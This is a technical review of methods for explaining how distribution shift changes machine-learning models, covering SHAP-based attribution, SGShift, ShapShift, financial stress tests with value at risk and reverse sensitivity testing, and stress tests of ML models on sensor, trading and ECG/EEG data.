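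The simplest baseline, called "attribution × shift", scored 0.07 on average. It multiplies each SHAP value by 1 if a statistical test finds that the feature's distribution has changed and by 0 otherwise, so it ignores the size of the shift. Another baseline, the absolute difference between the SHAP values of the new input and its old partner, also averaged 0.07. Multiplying each SHAP value by the distance the feature moved would have been a stronger baseline, because for a linear model, a feature's coefficient times that distance is exactly its Shapley share of the change in the prediction. The experiments therefore don't show how much of XPE's advantage a simple calculation could match.

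Corrupting an image rarely changes what it depicts, so these tests satisfied the main assumption almost by design. For every corruption, more than 85% of the transferred labels were correct. The results on tabular data were much weaker. The researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's mean, and correlated the column's attribution with the actual change in loss. Across four datasets and two types of model, XPE's correlation was always higher than those of both rival methods, but it was 0.12 or lower in seven of the eight cases.

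An audio experiment tested a more realistic shift, using a network that had learned to recognise spoken digits from men's voices only. As the share of women in the test recordings rose from none to all, XPE and XPPE assigned a growing share of importance to the frequencies that differ between men's and women's voices, while the other methods' shares hardly changed. The experiment matched recordings on the network's internal activations because matching on 51,529 raw input values would have been impractical. The test checks whether importance moves toward the expected frequencies, but it doesn't establish how much of the error those frequencies caused.

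### Correcting the old model with few features

SGShift, the method of Lyu and colleagues for concept shifts, uses new labels to correct the fixed model h. It solves this problem:

minimise over δ: average loss( h(x) + Σ δⱼxⱼ , y ) + λ Σ |δⱼ|

The penalty λ pushes most of the coefficients δⱼ to zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the explanation. If the true coefficient of x₁ in the linear example falls from 1 to 0, the correction is close to −1 for x₁ and zero for x₂.

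A nonzero correction can also come from an error the old model already had. If the true coefficient of x₂ was 4.5 all along and the model's is 5, the basic method would report a changed relation once x₂ began to vary. A second version, SGShift-A, fits a shared correction to the old and new data together and penalises it less than the correction for the new data alone, so it should put the −0.5 into the shared correction. But it would probably do the same if the true coefficient had fallen from 5 to 4.5, because x₂ varied too little in the old data to distinguish the two cases.

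The third version, SGShift-K, guards against false discoveries. For every feature, it creates a "knockoff", a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. It selects a feature only if that feature contributes clearly more to the correction than its knockoff.

Lyu and colleagues tested the three versions on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, hospitalisation for COVID-19, and the cost of treating critically ill patients (the SUPPORT2 dataset). They kept the real inputs but generated the labels from a model, then changed the effects of randomly chosen features in the new data. An AUC of 1 means a method ranked every changed feature above every unchanged one. In each cell, the first number is for old models of the same type as the one that generated the labels, and the second is for old models of a different type.

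| Data | Features changed | SHAP baseline | SGShift | SGShift-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Few | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
| COVID-19 | Few | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| SUPPORT2 | Few | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Diabetes | Over 60% | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| COVID-19 | Over 60% | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.93 |
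| SUPPORT2 | Over 60% | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

SGShift-K performed best throughout, even when most features had changed and the assumption of a sparse correction was false. In that setting, the basic version did worse than SHAP on the COVID-19 data. On SUPPORT2, SGShift-K found over half of the changed features from 100 new labelled cases, with a false-positive rate of 5%. A stricter procedure that limits the share of false discoveries had much less power on the diabetes data, where it found between 21% and 50% of the changed features.

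The SHAP baseline trains one model on the old data and another on the new, then ranks features by how much their SHAP values differ between the two. Its scores therefore don't show how well SHAP works on a fixed model, and chance differences between the two fits add noise. The simulated changes may also have favored SGShift, because they were added to the old relation much like the correction it fits, although SGShift also did well in a test where features changed through their interactions.

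On the real labels, the correction recovered 90% of the lost performance using less than a third of the features. In 87 cases where an income model lost performance in another American state, the correction always needed fewer than half of the features. However, a small correction can restore performance without identifying what broke. In the two-sensor example, the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 loses accuracy when the second sensor fails. The best correction adds about 0.49 to the weight of x₁ and subtracts 0.50 from the weight of x₂. SGShift would therefore flag both sensors. This is right by its own definition, because both sensors' relations to the label have changed, but it would mislead a technician looking for the failed sensor. A causal graph could single out the second sensor, but the method of Zhang and colleagues would need a record of the true signal, which nobody has.

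For COVID-19, Lyu and colleagues compared 11,268 patients diagnosed before 2022 with 2,219 diagnosed in January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. Respiratory failure ranked first for every type of model and had a negative correction, as did abnormal breathing. These negative corrections fit other evidence that Omicron infects lung cells less effectively. The selected features also included chronic heart disease and ages 45 to 64, which may have mattered relatively more once severe lung disease became rarer.

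The lupus finding is harder to assess. Lyu and colleagues trained a model on the activity of 1,000 genes in the B cells of 149 people of European ancestry, with and without lupus. Its AUC fell from 1.0 among Europeans to 0.84 among 107 people of Asian ancestry, and SGShift-K selected six genes. Earlier studies had found that two of them differ in activity between the two populations, and that the other four are linked to genetic variants common in Europeans but rare in East Asians. But a difference in a gene's average activity is a covariate shift, and doesn't show that the gene's relation to lupus differs between the populations. With so many genes and so few people, some of the drop may also come from overfitting. The researchers claim only that the genes are biologically plausible. It would help to check how often six random genes have equally good support in the literature.

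### Subgroups and the mean prediction

*ShapShift* addresses the narrower question of why a model's average prediction changed. For example, a bank might want to know why its model approves more loans than last year. The method uses Shapley values to divide the change among the probabilities at the splits of a decision tree, such as the share of applicants who have a job and the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000.

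Suppose a model approves 10% of applicants without a job, 40% of those with a job and a low income, and 90% of those with a job and a high income. The share of applicants with a job rises from 50% to 80%, and the share of employed applicants with a low income falls from 60% to 40%. The approval rate rises from 35% to 58%. It would have been 50% if only employment had changed and 40% if only incomes had. Averaging the effect of each change over the two possible orders attributes ½(15 + 18) = 16.5 points to employment and ½(5 + 8) = 6.5 to income.

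When the model is a single decision tree, the method divides the whole change among the tree's splits. For an ensemble, it analyses each tree separately and adds one more player, the change in the ensemble's average prediction within the tree's leaves. The tree's splits don't explain this part, and the method picks the tree for which it is smallest. For other models, such as neural networks, it grows a tree designed to keep the unexplained part small. On a diabetes dataset, a tree grown in the usual way left 73% of the change unexplained, and the specially grown one left 8%.

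The main test used 250 shifts in US Census data, each between two random combinations of state and year. The models predicted outcomes such as income, employment and commuting time. With seven split probabilities, the average unexplained share was below 6% for every type of model. The attributions also had a median correlation above 0.998 with the effect of reweighting the data to change one probability at a time. Some of this agreement is expected, because the attribution is itself an average over such changes.

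Two competing methods based on optimal transport, one of which works much like XPE, had median correlations of 0.875 and 0.755 and took about ten times as long. Their scores came from moving individual data points instead of reweighting them, so the results aren't fully comparable.

More than one explanation can account for nearly all of a change. In a random forest for breast cancer, the best of 100 trees left 0.4% of the change unexplained, and the method attributed most of the fall in predicted malignancy to a single property of the cell nuclei. Another tree with different splits could also explain the change almost fully but produce different subgroups, so the attributions depend on which tree the method chooses, particularly when features are correlated.

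ShapShift would also find nothing to explain in the linear example, because x₂ spreads out evenly around zero and the mean prediction stays the same. But the method works for the average of any function of the data. One could apply it to a feature's absolute SHAP value to divide the growth in that feature's influence among subgroups, though the published tests don't include this.

### What each method needs

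| Method | Quantity explained | New labels | Causal graph | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Change in performance | Yes | Yes | Old data cover the new cases |
| XPE | Estimated change in loss | No | No | Matched cases share a label |
| SGShift | Changed relation to the label | Yes | No | A correction with few features is enough |
| ShapShift | Change in the mean prediction | No | No | A small tree captures the change |

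All four methods need inputs from the new distribution, but XPE and ShapShift don't need labels. Without labels, XPE has to estimate the loss it explains, and ShapShift doesn't explain the loss at all. SGShift relies on sparsity instead of a causal graph, so it can't distinguish the source of a problem from the best way to compensate for it.

Of the test results, ShapShift's on census data carry over best to real shifts, because anyone can compute the mean prediction on both datasets and see how much of the change an explanation leaves out. The other three methods address error or changed relations, and their evidence comes largely from simulations that satisfy each method's own assumptions. The scores of 0.62 for XPE and above 0.9 for SGShift-K are therefore better read as upper estimates for data that may not satisfy those assumptions.

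Even the type of shift can be uncertain. Lyu and colleagues reweighted their three health datasets to correct for covariate shift and recovered at most 15% of the lost performance. They conclude that changes in the inputs alone can't explain the loss, but they also suspect that the samples were too small for the reweighting to work. If so, its failure is only weak evidence for a concept shift. Testing a repair is more informative. Adding older patients to the intensive-care data improved the model, as expected from the attribution to age. Researchers could test the other methods in the same way, by repairing the feature to which a method attributes the shift and comparing the gain with that from repairing another feature.

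### Supplying a hypothetical distribution

Every result above explains a shift that had already happened or that researchers had created. To use these methods to anticipate a future shift, a developer would have to supply the new distribution. This is easy with ShapShift. For example, she could calculate that if the share of loan applicants with a job fell from 50% to 30% and nothing else changed, the approval rate would drop from 35% to 25%. With the method of Zhang and colleagues, she could represent an older population by giving more weight to the elderly patients in the existing data, as long as there are enough of them.

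XPE would need invented inputs, such as photographs with simulated dirt on the lens. Its experiments on corrupted images show that this is feasible. SGShift would need both invented inputs and invented labels, and it would return whatever change those labels contained.

A developer who only wants to know which feature's influence would grow can recompute the fixed model's SHAP values on hypothetical inputs. She doesn't need any of the four methods for this, but she still has to choose the inputs.

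## How financial stress tests work

Banks and insurers often have to choose unfamiliar inputs to run through a model. Their models turn risk factors, such as interest rates, share prices and insurance claims, into a profit or loss, and they usually use past data to estimate how those factors behave. In a stress test, they calculate the loss under much worse conditions than usual. Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2023) note in *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* that insurers and banks have paid more attention to rare but extreme events since the 2007–08 financial crisis, and that regulators now rely on stress tests too.

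### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A risk measure reduces the distribution of possible losses to a single number. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2019), in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, define the two most common ones for a loss Y. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability α:

VaR_α(Y) = min { y : P(Y ≤ y) ≥ α }

Expected shortfall (ES) averages VaR over all the higher levels:

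ES_α(Y) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ from α to 1 of VaR_u(Y) du

If the 99% VaR is 10 million, the loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 10 million. For a continuous distribution, the 99% ES is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a portfolio loses 10 with probability 9%, 1,000 with probability 1%, and nothing otherwise. Its 95% VaR is 10, but its 95% ES is (4 × 10 + 1 × 1,000)/5 = 208. European rules use VaR to set capital requirements for insurers, while the rules for banks use ES.

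Both measures depend on the distribution they are given. Suppose f = x₁ + 5x₂ is a loss, with the same independent normal inputs as before. The table shows both measures when the standard deviation of x₂ is 0.02 and after it rises to 1. These figures, and the later ones for this model, were calculated for this report.

| Risk measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 2.34 | 11.9 |
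| 99% ES | 2.68 | 13.6 |

Like the SHAP scores from training, the first column is correct for the past but hardly reflects the coefficient of 5. ES has the same problem as VaR because the tail it averages comes from the same data. Similarly, if a bank has large holdings in a currency with a fixed exchange rate, its measured risk stays low until the government abandons the fixed rate.

### Historical, hypothetical and reverse scenarios

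In a forward stress test, the analyst chooses a scenario and calculates the loss. A historical scenario applies the market movements of an earlier crisis, such as autumn 2008, to today's portfolio. A hypothetical scenario is one that the analyst makes up. The simplest calculation multiplies each sensitivity by the size of its shock and adds up the results:

change in loss ≈ Σⱼ sensitivityⱼ × shockⱼ

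If a bond portfolio loses 4 million for each percentage point that interest rates rise, a rise of two points costs about 8 million.

This calculation assumes that the sensitivities stay constant, so starting from x₂ = 0, it would miss the threshold term 5·max(0, x₂ − 1) introduced earlier. Running the full model on the shocked inputs avoids this error.

A historical scenario can reveal an exposure that VaR misses if the scenario comes from a period outside the data used to estimate VaR. If x₂ swung widely twenty years ago, repeating that swing will reveal its coefficient. But if x₂ has never moved much, repeating its largest past movement changes the output by only about 0.4.

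A reverse stress test starts with a bad outcome and identifies circumstances that could cause it. In *Reverse stress test*, ACT Wiki, a reference site for corporate treasurers, gives business failure as the starting point. The European Central Bank announced a reverse stress test of 110 banks for 2026. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) report in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* that each bank had to identify geopolitical events that could reduce its Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital by at least 300 basis points. CET1 is a bank's highest-quality capital, which regulators compare with its risk-weighted assets.

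Hurlin and colleagues also quote 2009 guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. The committee expected reverse tests to "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks". Whether the tests do this depends on how analysts look for the causes. Experts construct the scenario in a qualitative test, while in a quantitative test analysts fix a critical loss and search a probability model for the scenarios most strongly associated with it.

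### Reverse sensitivity testing

Pesenti and colleagues' quantitative method looks for a new distribution instead of a single scenario. It has three steps:

1. Choose a damaging change in the distribution of the output, such as a 10% rise in VaR.
2. Find the distribution Q that produces this change and is as close as possible to the original distribution P.
3. Measure how far the distribution of each input has moved between P and Q.

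An input that moves a lot counts as one that could "break the model". They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which Q changes the probability of case x, then

D_KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log w] = E_P[w log w]

The divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to cases that are impossible under P.

A stress on VaR alone gives each loss one of two weights. Suppose an insurer wants to raise its 90% VaR to a level q that only 2% of losses currently reach. Losses at or above q must then make up 10% of the new distribution, so each gets a weight of 0.10/0.02 = 5, and every other loss gets 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92. If the insurer also raises ES, the weights above q increase exponentially with the loss.

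Reweighting needs only one set of simulated cases. The analyst runs the model once on each case, calculates a weight for the case from the model's output, and uses the weights to estimate the new distribution of every input. This saves a lot of time when the model is slow, but it cannot add cases that the simulation never produced.

Pesenti and colleagues illustrate the method with an insurer that has two lines of business. An inflation factor multiplies the claims from both lines, and a reinsurer covers part of the total but may default. They simulated 100,000 cases and raised the 90% VaR of the insurer's net loss by 10%.

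| Input | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, first line | 150 → 156 | 35 → 41 |
| Claims, second line | 200 → 201 | 20 → 21 |
| Inflation factor | 1.05 → 1.05 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| Share of reinsurance lost to default | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.24 |

They conclude that the insurer is most sensitive to the first line and to the reinsurer's default. The reverse test barely changes inflation, although inflation multiplies every claim. If inflation were 20% instead of 5%, average claims before reinsurance would rise by 350 × 0.15 = 52.5, more than their standard deviation of 42. The reverse test can't produce this scenario because the simulation cuts off the inflation factor at its 99.9th percentile, about 1.12, so any distribution that includes 1.20 has infinite divergence.

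Correlation also affects the results. Pesenti and colleagues simulated defaults that become more severe when claims are high, so some of the movement in the last row reflects high claims. An input that the model ignores would also move if it were correlated with the loss, much as conditional SHAP would give it credit. The researchers therefore also propose a version of their sensitivity measure that controls for dependence between inputs.

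### Why a condition on the mean gives exponential weights

Suppose the analyst wants the mean output to equal m. She needs weights that minimise E_P[w log w] while satisfying E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[wY] = m. With a multiplier for each condition, the Lagrangian is

E_P[ w log w − θwY − κw ]

Setting its derivative with respect to the weight of each case to zero gives log w + 1 − θY − κ = 0. The weight is therefore proportional to exp(θY), and dividing by the average makes the weights average 1:

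w* = exp(θY) / E_P[exp(θY)]

The number θ is whatever value makes the mean equal m. To see that these weights minimise the divergence, let Q* be the distribution they produce and Q any other distribution with mean output m. Then

D_KL(Q‖P) = D_KL(Q‖Q*) + E_Q[log w*]

The last term equals θm − log E_P[exp(θY)], which is the same for every Q with the required mean. The first term is zero only if Q equals Q*, so Q* is the unique solution.

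Pesenti and colleagues credit Csiszár (1975) with the first study of conditions of this type. Kroell and colleagues obtain weights of the same form for an insurer whose claims arrive at random times. The claims arrive at a constant average rate in the original model, but under the stressed distribution their rate and size depend on the time and on the losses so far.

### Both kinds of test on the two-feature model

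For f = x₁ + 5x₂, suppose the reverse test must raise the mean output from 0 to 3. The weight exp(θ(x₁ + 5x₂)) splits into one factor per feature. Multiplying a normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ by exp(θax) moves its mean to θaσ² and leaves σ unchanged. The mean of x₁ therefore moves by θ, and the mean of x₂ by 5 × 0.02² × θ = 0.002θ. The mean output rises by θ + 5 × 0.002θ = 1.01θ, so θ ≈ 2.97.

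The table compares this result with other ways of moving the means.

| Test | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Change in output | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse test, output +3 | 2.97 | 0.006 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Same output through x₂ alone | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 450 |
| Hypothetical shock of 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hypothetical shock of 1 to x₂ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1,250 |

In the reverse test, almost the whole rise comes from x₁. It moves by 2.97 standard deviations and x₂ by 0.297, the same ten-to-one ratio as their mean absolute SHAP values on the training data. The ratios match because both quantities are proportional to the coefficient times the standard deviation. The hypothetical shock to x₂ reveals the coefficient of 5 only because someone chose a shock of fifty standard deviations. If the analyst had set each shock at three standard deviations, the output would have changed by 3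 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂.

The reverse test would fail even if the analyst knew exactly how the output was going to change. When the standard deviation of x₂ rises to 1, the output's variance rises from 1.01 to 26. The closest distribution with an output variance of 26 increases the standard deviation of x₁ from 1 to 5.05 and that of x₂ only from 0.020 to 0.022. It reproduces the new output distribution exactly, but the test would wrongly identify x₁ as the main feature that changed.

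Pesenti and colleagues score each input's movement between −1 and 1. The score is the change in the input's mean divided by the largest change in the same direction that the same weights could produce if assigned to different cases. Here the scores are 0.995 for x₁ and 0.10 for x₂. Because a high score does not guarantee that changing the input would greatly change the output, they add a forward score, which applies the same weights to the input and measures the effect on the output. In this model the forward scores are also 0.995 and 0.10. The forward score cannot reveal x₂'s importance either, because it still reweights values from the old distribution.

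Large stresses are also hard to estimate from simulations. A rise of 3 is about three standard deviations of the output, and it makes the weights so uneven that 100,000 simulated cases provide about as much information as 13 equally weighted ones.

### Other measures of distance

*Stress Testing with f-divergences* (Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas, 2026) treats both forward and reverse tests as minimising an f-divergence, a family that includes KL divergence. According to Kroell and colleagues, Pesenti (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is based on optimal transport, and also covers other risk measures, including conditions on expected utility.

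Neither change would help with x₂. In both approaches, a reverse test on the output gives each past case a weight that depends only on its output, so the average x₂ among cases with output y stays at 0.00198y. If the mean output rises by 3, the mean of x₂ must therefore rise by about 0.006, whichever divergence the analyst chooses.

The result changes if we measure the squared distance that the inputs move. The smallest movement that raises the output by 3 then shifts x₁ by 0.12 and x₂ by 0.58. This measure does reveal x₂, but it depends on the units, as the plain gradient did. If we record x₂ in hundredths, the smallest movement shifts x₁ by 2.99 and hardly moves x₂. The KL divergence avoids this dependence by measuring movements relative to past variation, which is also why it makes a large movement in x₂ look nearly impossible.

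### Severity against plausibility

A stress test should be severe enough to matter and plausible enough for managers to act on it. Kroell and colleagues cite Breuer and Csiszár (2013) on how hard it is to choose scenarios that are both realistic and dangerous. For example, the shock of 1 to x₂ is the most informative scenario in the table above, but anyone who judged it by past data would reject it.

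Several researchers have replaced this judgement with a calculation. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2012) look for the worst outcome among scenarios within a plausibility limit. They measure plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations and adjusts for correlations. With a limit of 3, the worst scenario for the two-feature model is x₁ = 2.99 and x₂ = 0.006. Others look for the worst distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the original. Pesenti and colleagues instead fix the severity and minimise the divergence. In the example, these calculations all identify x₁ as the feature that will matter, because they measure plausibility against the same past data.

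Hurlin and colleagues fix the severity too, but they look for the most probable scenario that reaches it. They argue that Pesenti and colleagues' approach is good at diagnosing a fragile model but may be harder to interpret, because it does not emphasise explicit scenarios. The criticism is reasonable, because a board can discuss a trade war more easily than a set of weights. Hurlin and colleagues also recommend reporting other scenarios that are nearly as probable, which could include different causes of the same loss. In the two-feature model, however, the most probable scenario is again x₁ = 2.97 and x₂ = 0.006, and a scenario driven by x₂ would not be probable enough to be reported alongside it.

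How much less likely the scenario (0, 0.6) is than (3, 0) depends heavily on the assumed distribution, although both give an output of 3. With normal features, (3, 0) has about 10¹⁹³ times the probability density of (0, 0.6). If the features instead follow Student t-distributions with three degrees of freedom and scales of 1 and 0.02, the ratio is about 5,700. Past data near the centre of a distribution provide little evidence about which assumption is right thirty standard deviations away. Hurlin and colleagues mention work that extends reverse tests to skewed and heavy-tailed distributions, which seems worthwhile, but in this example (3, 0) is more likely under both assumptions.

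They also note that quantitative models can use market data, which reflect what investors expect. This partly answers the objection that such tests only look backwards. The price of insurance against a currency collapse, for example, may rise before the currency moves. But market data help only when investors have noticed the risk and someone trades a contract on it.

Severity also depends on how the threshold is calculated, which is easy to get wrong. Hurlin and colleagues present their threshold as equivalent to the European Central Bank's 300 basis points, but they calculate it by multiplying the bank's capital ratio by 0.97. A fall of 300 basis points normally means three percentage points, which would take a bank's ratio from 15% to 12%. Their formula lowers it only to 14.55%. The method works with any threshold, but with this one it would accept much milder scenarios than the regulator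 appears to have intended.

An analyst can also work out how far each factor would have to move on its own to cause the unacceptable loss, without using past data to judge whether that move is plausible. To raise the output by 3, x₁ would have to move by 3 and x₂ by 0.6. She can then ask someone who understands what determines x₂ whether a move of 0.6 is possible. If x₂ were an exchange rate that the government had held fixed, that person might examine the government's currency reserves instead of the rate's history.

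## Stress tests applied to machine-learning models

In machine learning, "stress test" can mean almost any check under conditions harder than ordinary test data. Some of these tests closely resemble financial stress tests because they reweight past cases or apply a shock to an input, while others share only the name. Testers who reweight past cases can measure error because they still have the labels, but they can't produce values that never occurred. They can go beyond the old data by changing the values, but then they usually don't know the right answers.

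### Reweighting one feature at a time

Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interpretability*, use the same exponential weights as reverse sensitivity testing, but took the idea from research on computer simulations rather than finance. They also run the test forwards, raising or lowering the mean of one feature and recording how the model's predictions change. The weights depend only on that feature's value and change the data as little as possible. The tester already has the model's prediction for every case, so she only needs to recalculate weighted averages, such as the share of positive predictions or the error rate.

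Bachoc and colleagues compare features measured in different units by moving each feature's mean between its 5th and 95th percentiles. They trained three types of model to predict whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year, then shifted the means of five features in 6,400 held-out cases. Raising the average level of education clearly increased the share of predicted high earners. Raising average working hours increased the error rate the most, which they explain by noting that people who work long hours don't always earn more. A feature's effect on errors depends on whether its mean rises or falls, which a single importance score would not show.

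They also stressed each of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits. This took about 9 seconds, whereas averaging SHAP values over all the test images of a seven took about 10 hours. The method is fast because it never runs the model on a new input, but this also means it can't distinguish between two networks that make the same predictions on the test images but rely on different pixels. The network in this experiment was over 99% accurate, so any other network of similar accuracy would produce nearly the same results.

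The two-sensor example shows the same problem. Raising the mean of the second sensor by 1 also raises the mean of the first by 0.99, because the readings almost always agree. The output therefore rises by 0.99 in model A, which ignores the second sensor, and by 1 in model B, which uses only that sensor. Marginal SHAP, by contrast, easily distinguishes the two models.

Bachoc and colleagues can also stress the covariance between two features while keeping their means fixed, but this does not simulate a failed sensor well. The smallest reweighting that removes the covariance favours cases in which both readings are close to zero. The standard deviation of each sensor falls from 1 to 0.14, so the stressed data represent two sensors that barely vary rather than one that returns random readings. Requiring the standard deviations to stay at 1 doesn't help, because the old data contain almost no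 cases in which the two readings differ greatly.

### Reaching values absent from the data

Reweighting can't move a feature's mean outside the range of its observed values. For the model f = x₁ + 5x₂, the largest of 10,000 training values of x₂ is about 0.08, so reweighting can't raise the mean output through x₂ by more than about 0.4. Within the recommended percentiles, the output changes by up to 1.64 for x₁ and 0.16 for x₂, the same ten-to-one ratio as their SHAP influences in training.

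Bachoc and colleagues regard this restriction as an advantage. They argue that a model is valid only near its training distribution, and that artificially raising one feature can create cases that would never occur. This is reasonable for explaining a model's present behaviour. But forecasting whether a feature's influence will grow involves inputs that have not yet occurred, so the restriction excludes the cases that matter most.

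In *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022) move the feature values themselves. The user specifies new quantiles for a feature, and the method finds the distribution that satisfies them with the least total squared movement. One of their examples is an economic stress test in which the median wage falls from $2,000 to $1,800. The smallest movement lowers every wage between $1,800 and $2,000 to exactly $1,800 and leaves the rest unchanged. This creates an implausible spike at $1,800, and they offer a smoothed version that avoids such jumps.

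The method can also widen a feature's range. Stretching x₂ from ±0.08 to ±3 would reveal both the coefficient of 5 and the hidden term 5·max(0, x₂ − 1), but the user has to choose a wide enough range. The method preserves the dependence between features by design, so a stretched second sensor would still rise and fall with the first, and the test could not simulate a broken sensor either. Because nobody knows the correct label for a case whose x₂ has moved from 0.02 to 1, the test measures how the output responds but not whether the response is wrong.

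### Searching for failures in a trading model

Past data provide a particularly narrow range of scenarios in finance. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Black-box model risk in finance* that a market has only one history, and that models trained on it may do well in calm periods by sacrificing performance in rare, turbulent ones. Alternatively, an algorithm can search for damaging inputs.

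In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) stress-tested a trading system they had built for eight randomly chosen S&P 500 companies. They collected five years of tweets about the companies and turned them into 13 daily features, such as average sentiment and number of tweets. A neural network used these features and past prices to forecast the distribution of each day's price change. If the forecast exceeded a threshold, the system bought shares when the market opened and sold them when it closed.

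The search works as follows:

1. Choose a property of the forecast distribution, such as its mean, and a direction in which to change it.
2. Compute the gradient of that property with respect to each feature.
3. Move the feature with the largest gradient by a small step, unless this would take it outside its historical range.
4. Repeat for each day of the input and for a set number of rounds.

Small changes to the features made the forecasts worse almost every time. For Autodesk and BorgWarner, the two companies reported in most detail, 35 of 36 error measurements increased. The effect on profits was less consistent. A strategy of buying BorgWarner shares after any positive forecast originally returned 4.3% over the test period. It lost more than 4% when the feature changes shifted the mean forecast in either direction, but earned 8.7% when they made the forecasts less certain. Profits can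 rise even when forecasts get worse, because a worse forecast affects profit only if it changes a trade, and the change may avoid a loss.

Deza and colleagues conclude that a stress test should cover the whole system, not only the forecasting model, and their results for Charter Communications support this. When the search raised the mean forecast, the more cautious strategy traded on 26.3% of days instead of 7.4%, and its average return per trade fell from 0.73% to 0.27%. Multiplying the share of days by the return per trade shows that the total return rose by about 30%. Deza and colleagues say the total fell to a third, but that describes the average return per trade.

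The experiment also used the price changes that followed the original tweets. This is appropriate if someone posts fake tweets that fool the model but not the market. If investors' mood had changed, prices would probably have changed too, so the altered inputs are closer to corrupted data than to the "adverse market conditions" in the paper. The trading model was also weak. On Autodesk, it gained over 6,000% on the training data and lost 11.3% on the test data. Because the model had so little skill, changes in its trades could easily raise or lower profits by chance.

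A gradient search finds x₂ in the linear example immediately, because the gradient with respect to x₂ is 5. But if x₂ has to stay within its historical range, the search can add only 0.4 to the output by changing x₂ before it has to change x₁. It would never find the term 5·max(0, x₂ − 1), because that term's gradient is zero throughout the range.

### Equally accurate models under targeted tests

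The best-known use of the term in machine learning has little to do with finance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, defined a stress test as an evaluation that probes a model with specially designed inputs. They described three kinds:

- **Stratified tests** compare performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types.
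- **Shifted tests** measure average performance on a changed distribution, such as blurred photographs.
- **Contrastive tests** change one input in a specific way and check whether the output responds as it should.

Researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. The models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, but their results diverged on the stress tests. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. If a shift had only made the task harder, all the models should have deteriorated by similar amounts. The differences suggest that the training data had left part of the models' behaviour undetermined.

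No ordinary test set would distinguish the two-sensor models, but stress tests can. A contrastive test that raises only the second reading by 1 changes A's output by 0, B's by 1 and C's by 0.5. A shifted test that replaces the second reading with random values triples B's error and leaves A's unchanged. Unlike reweighting, both tests create pairs of readings that disagree, but someone must first think of testing the sensors separately.

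Underspecification also means that a stress test is evidence only about the model tested. If a developer retrains the model with a new seed, she has to repeat the test, even if the new model is just as accurate.

### Reversing an association

A reweighting test can be very informative when the old data contain every combination it needs. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) designed one for models that diagnose patients from heart (ECG) or brain (EEG) recordings. If a hospital records most of its healthy patients on one machine and most of its sick patients on another, a model may learn to recognise the machine.

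Suppose that machine A recorded 40 healthy and 10 sick patients, and machine B recorded 10 healthy and 40 sick ones. A model that calls everyone on machine A healthy and everyone on machine B sick is 80% accurate. If we give a weight of 4 to the sick patients on A and the healthy ones on B, and a weight of 0.25 to everyone else, each machine and each diagnosis still accounts for half of the total weight. But the association between machine and diagnosis has reversed, and the model's accuracy falls to 20%.

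Mussabayeva and colleagues compare two classifiers that use the same pretrained network. They fit one to data with the association and a control to data reweighted to remove it. For each classifier, D is its AUROC under the original association minus its AUROC under the reversed one. The test measures

G = D(classifier fitted with the association) − D(control)

Subtracting the control's drop removes any effect that both classifiers share. If G is large enough, they remove the part of the network's internal representation that identifies the recording conditions. They approve this repair only if it reduces G more than removing random parts does and ordinary performance falls by no more than a preset limit.

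| Test | G before repair | G after repair | Change in ordinary AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, first training method | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Repair approved |
| EEG, second training method | 0.225 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Repair approved |
| ECG, ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Repair approved |
| ECG, ECGFounder, machines barely associated with diagnosis | 0.00007 | – | – | No reliance found |
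| ECG, CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Repair rejected |

The EEG results are the strongest check of the method because the researchers created the association themselves. They processed every recording in three ways that changed the signal but not the patient, so they knew what the classifier had learned to use. The main ECG tests of ECGFounder and CLEF-Small used 8,888 real recordings made on two machines at one site, with 82% of patients normal on one and 29% on the other. The machines also differed in the patients they served and the years they were in use. A classifier given only age, sex and year of recording had a G of 0.061, so much of the machine's apparent effect probably reflects the patients. The test that found no reliance used a different pair of machines at another site.

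The test also distinguishes the information in a network's representation from the information a classifier uses. The machine was easier to identify from ECGFounder's representation than from CLEF-Small's, yet the classifier built on CLEF-Small was more vulnerable. SHAP would be awkward to apply here because the machine is not an input feature and its traces are spread through the whole recording.

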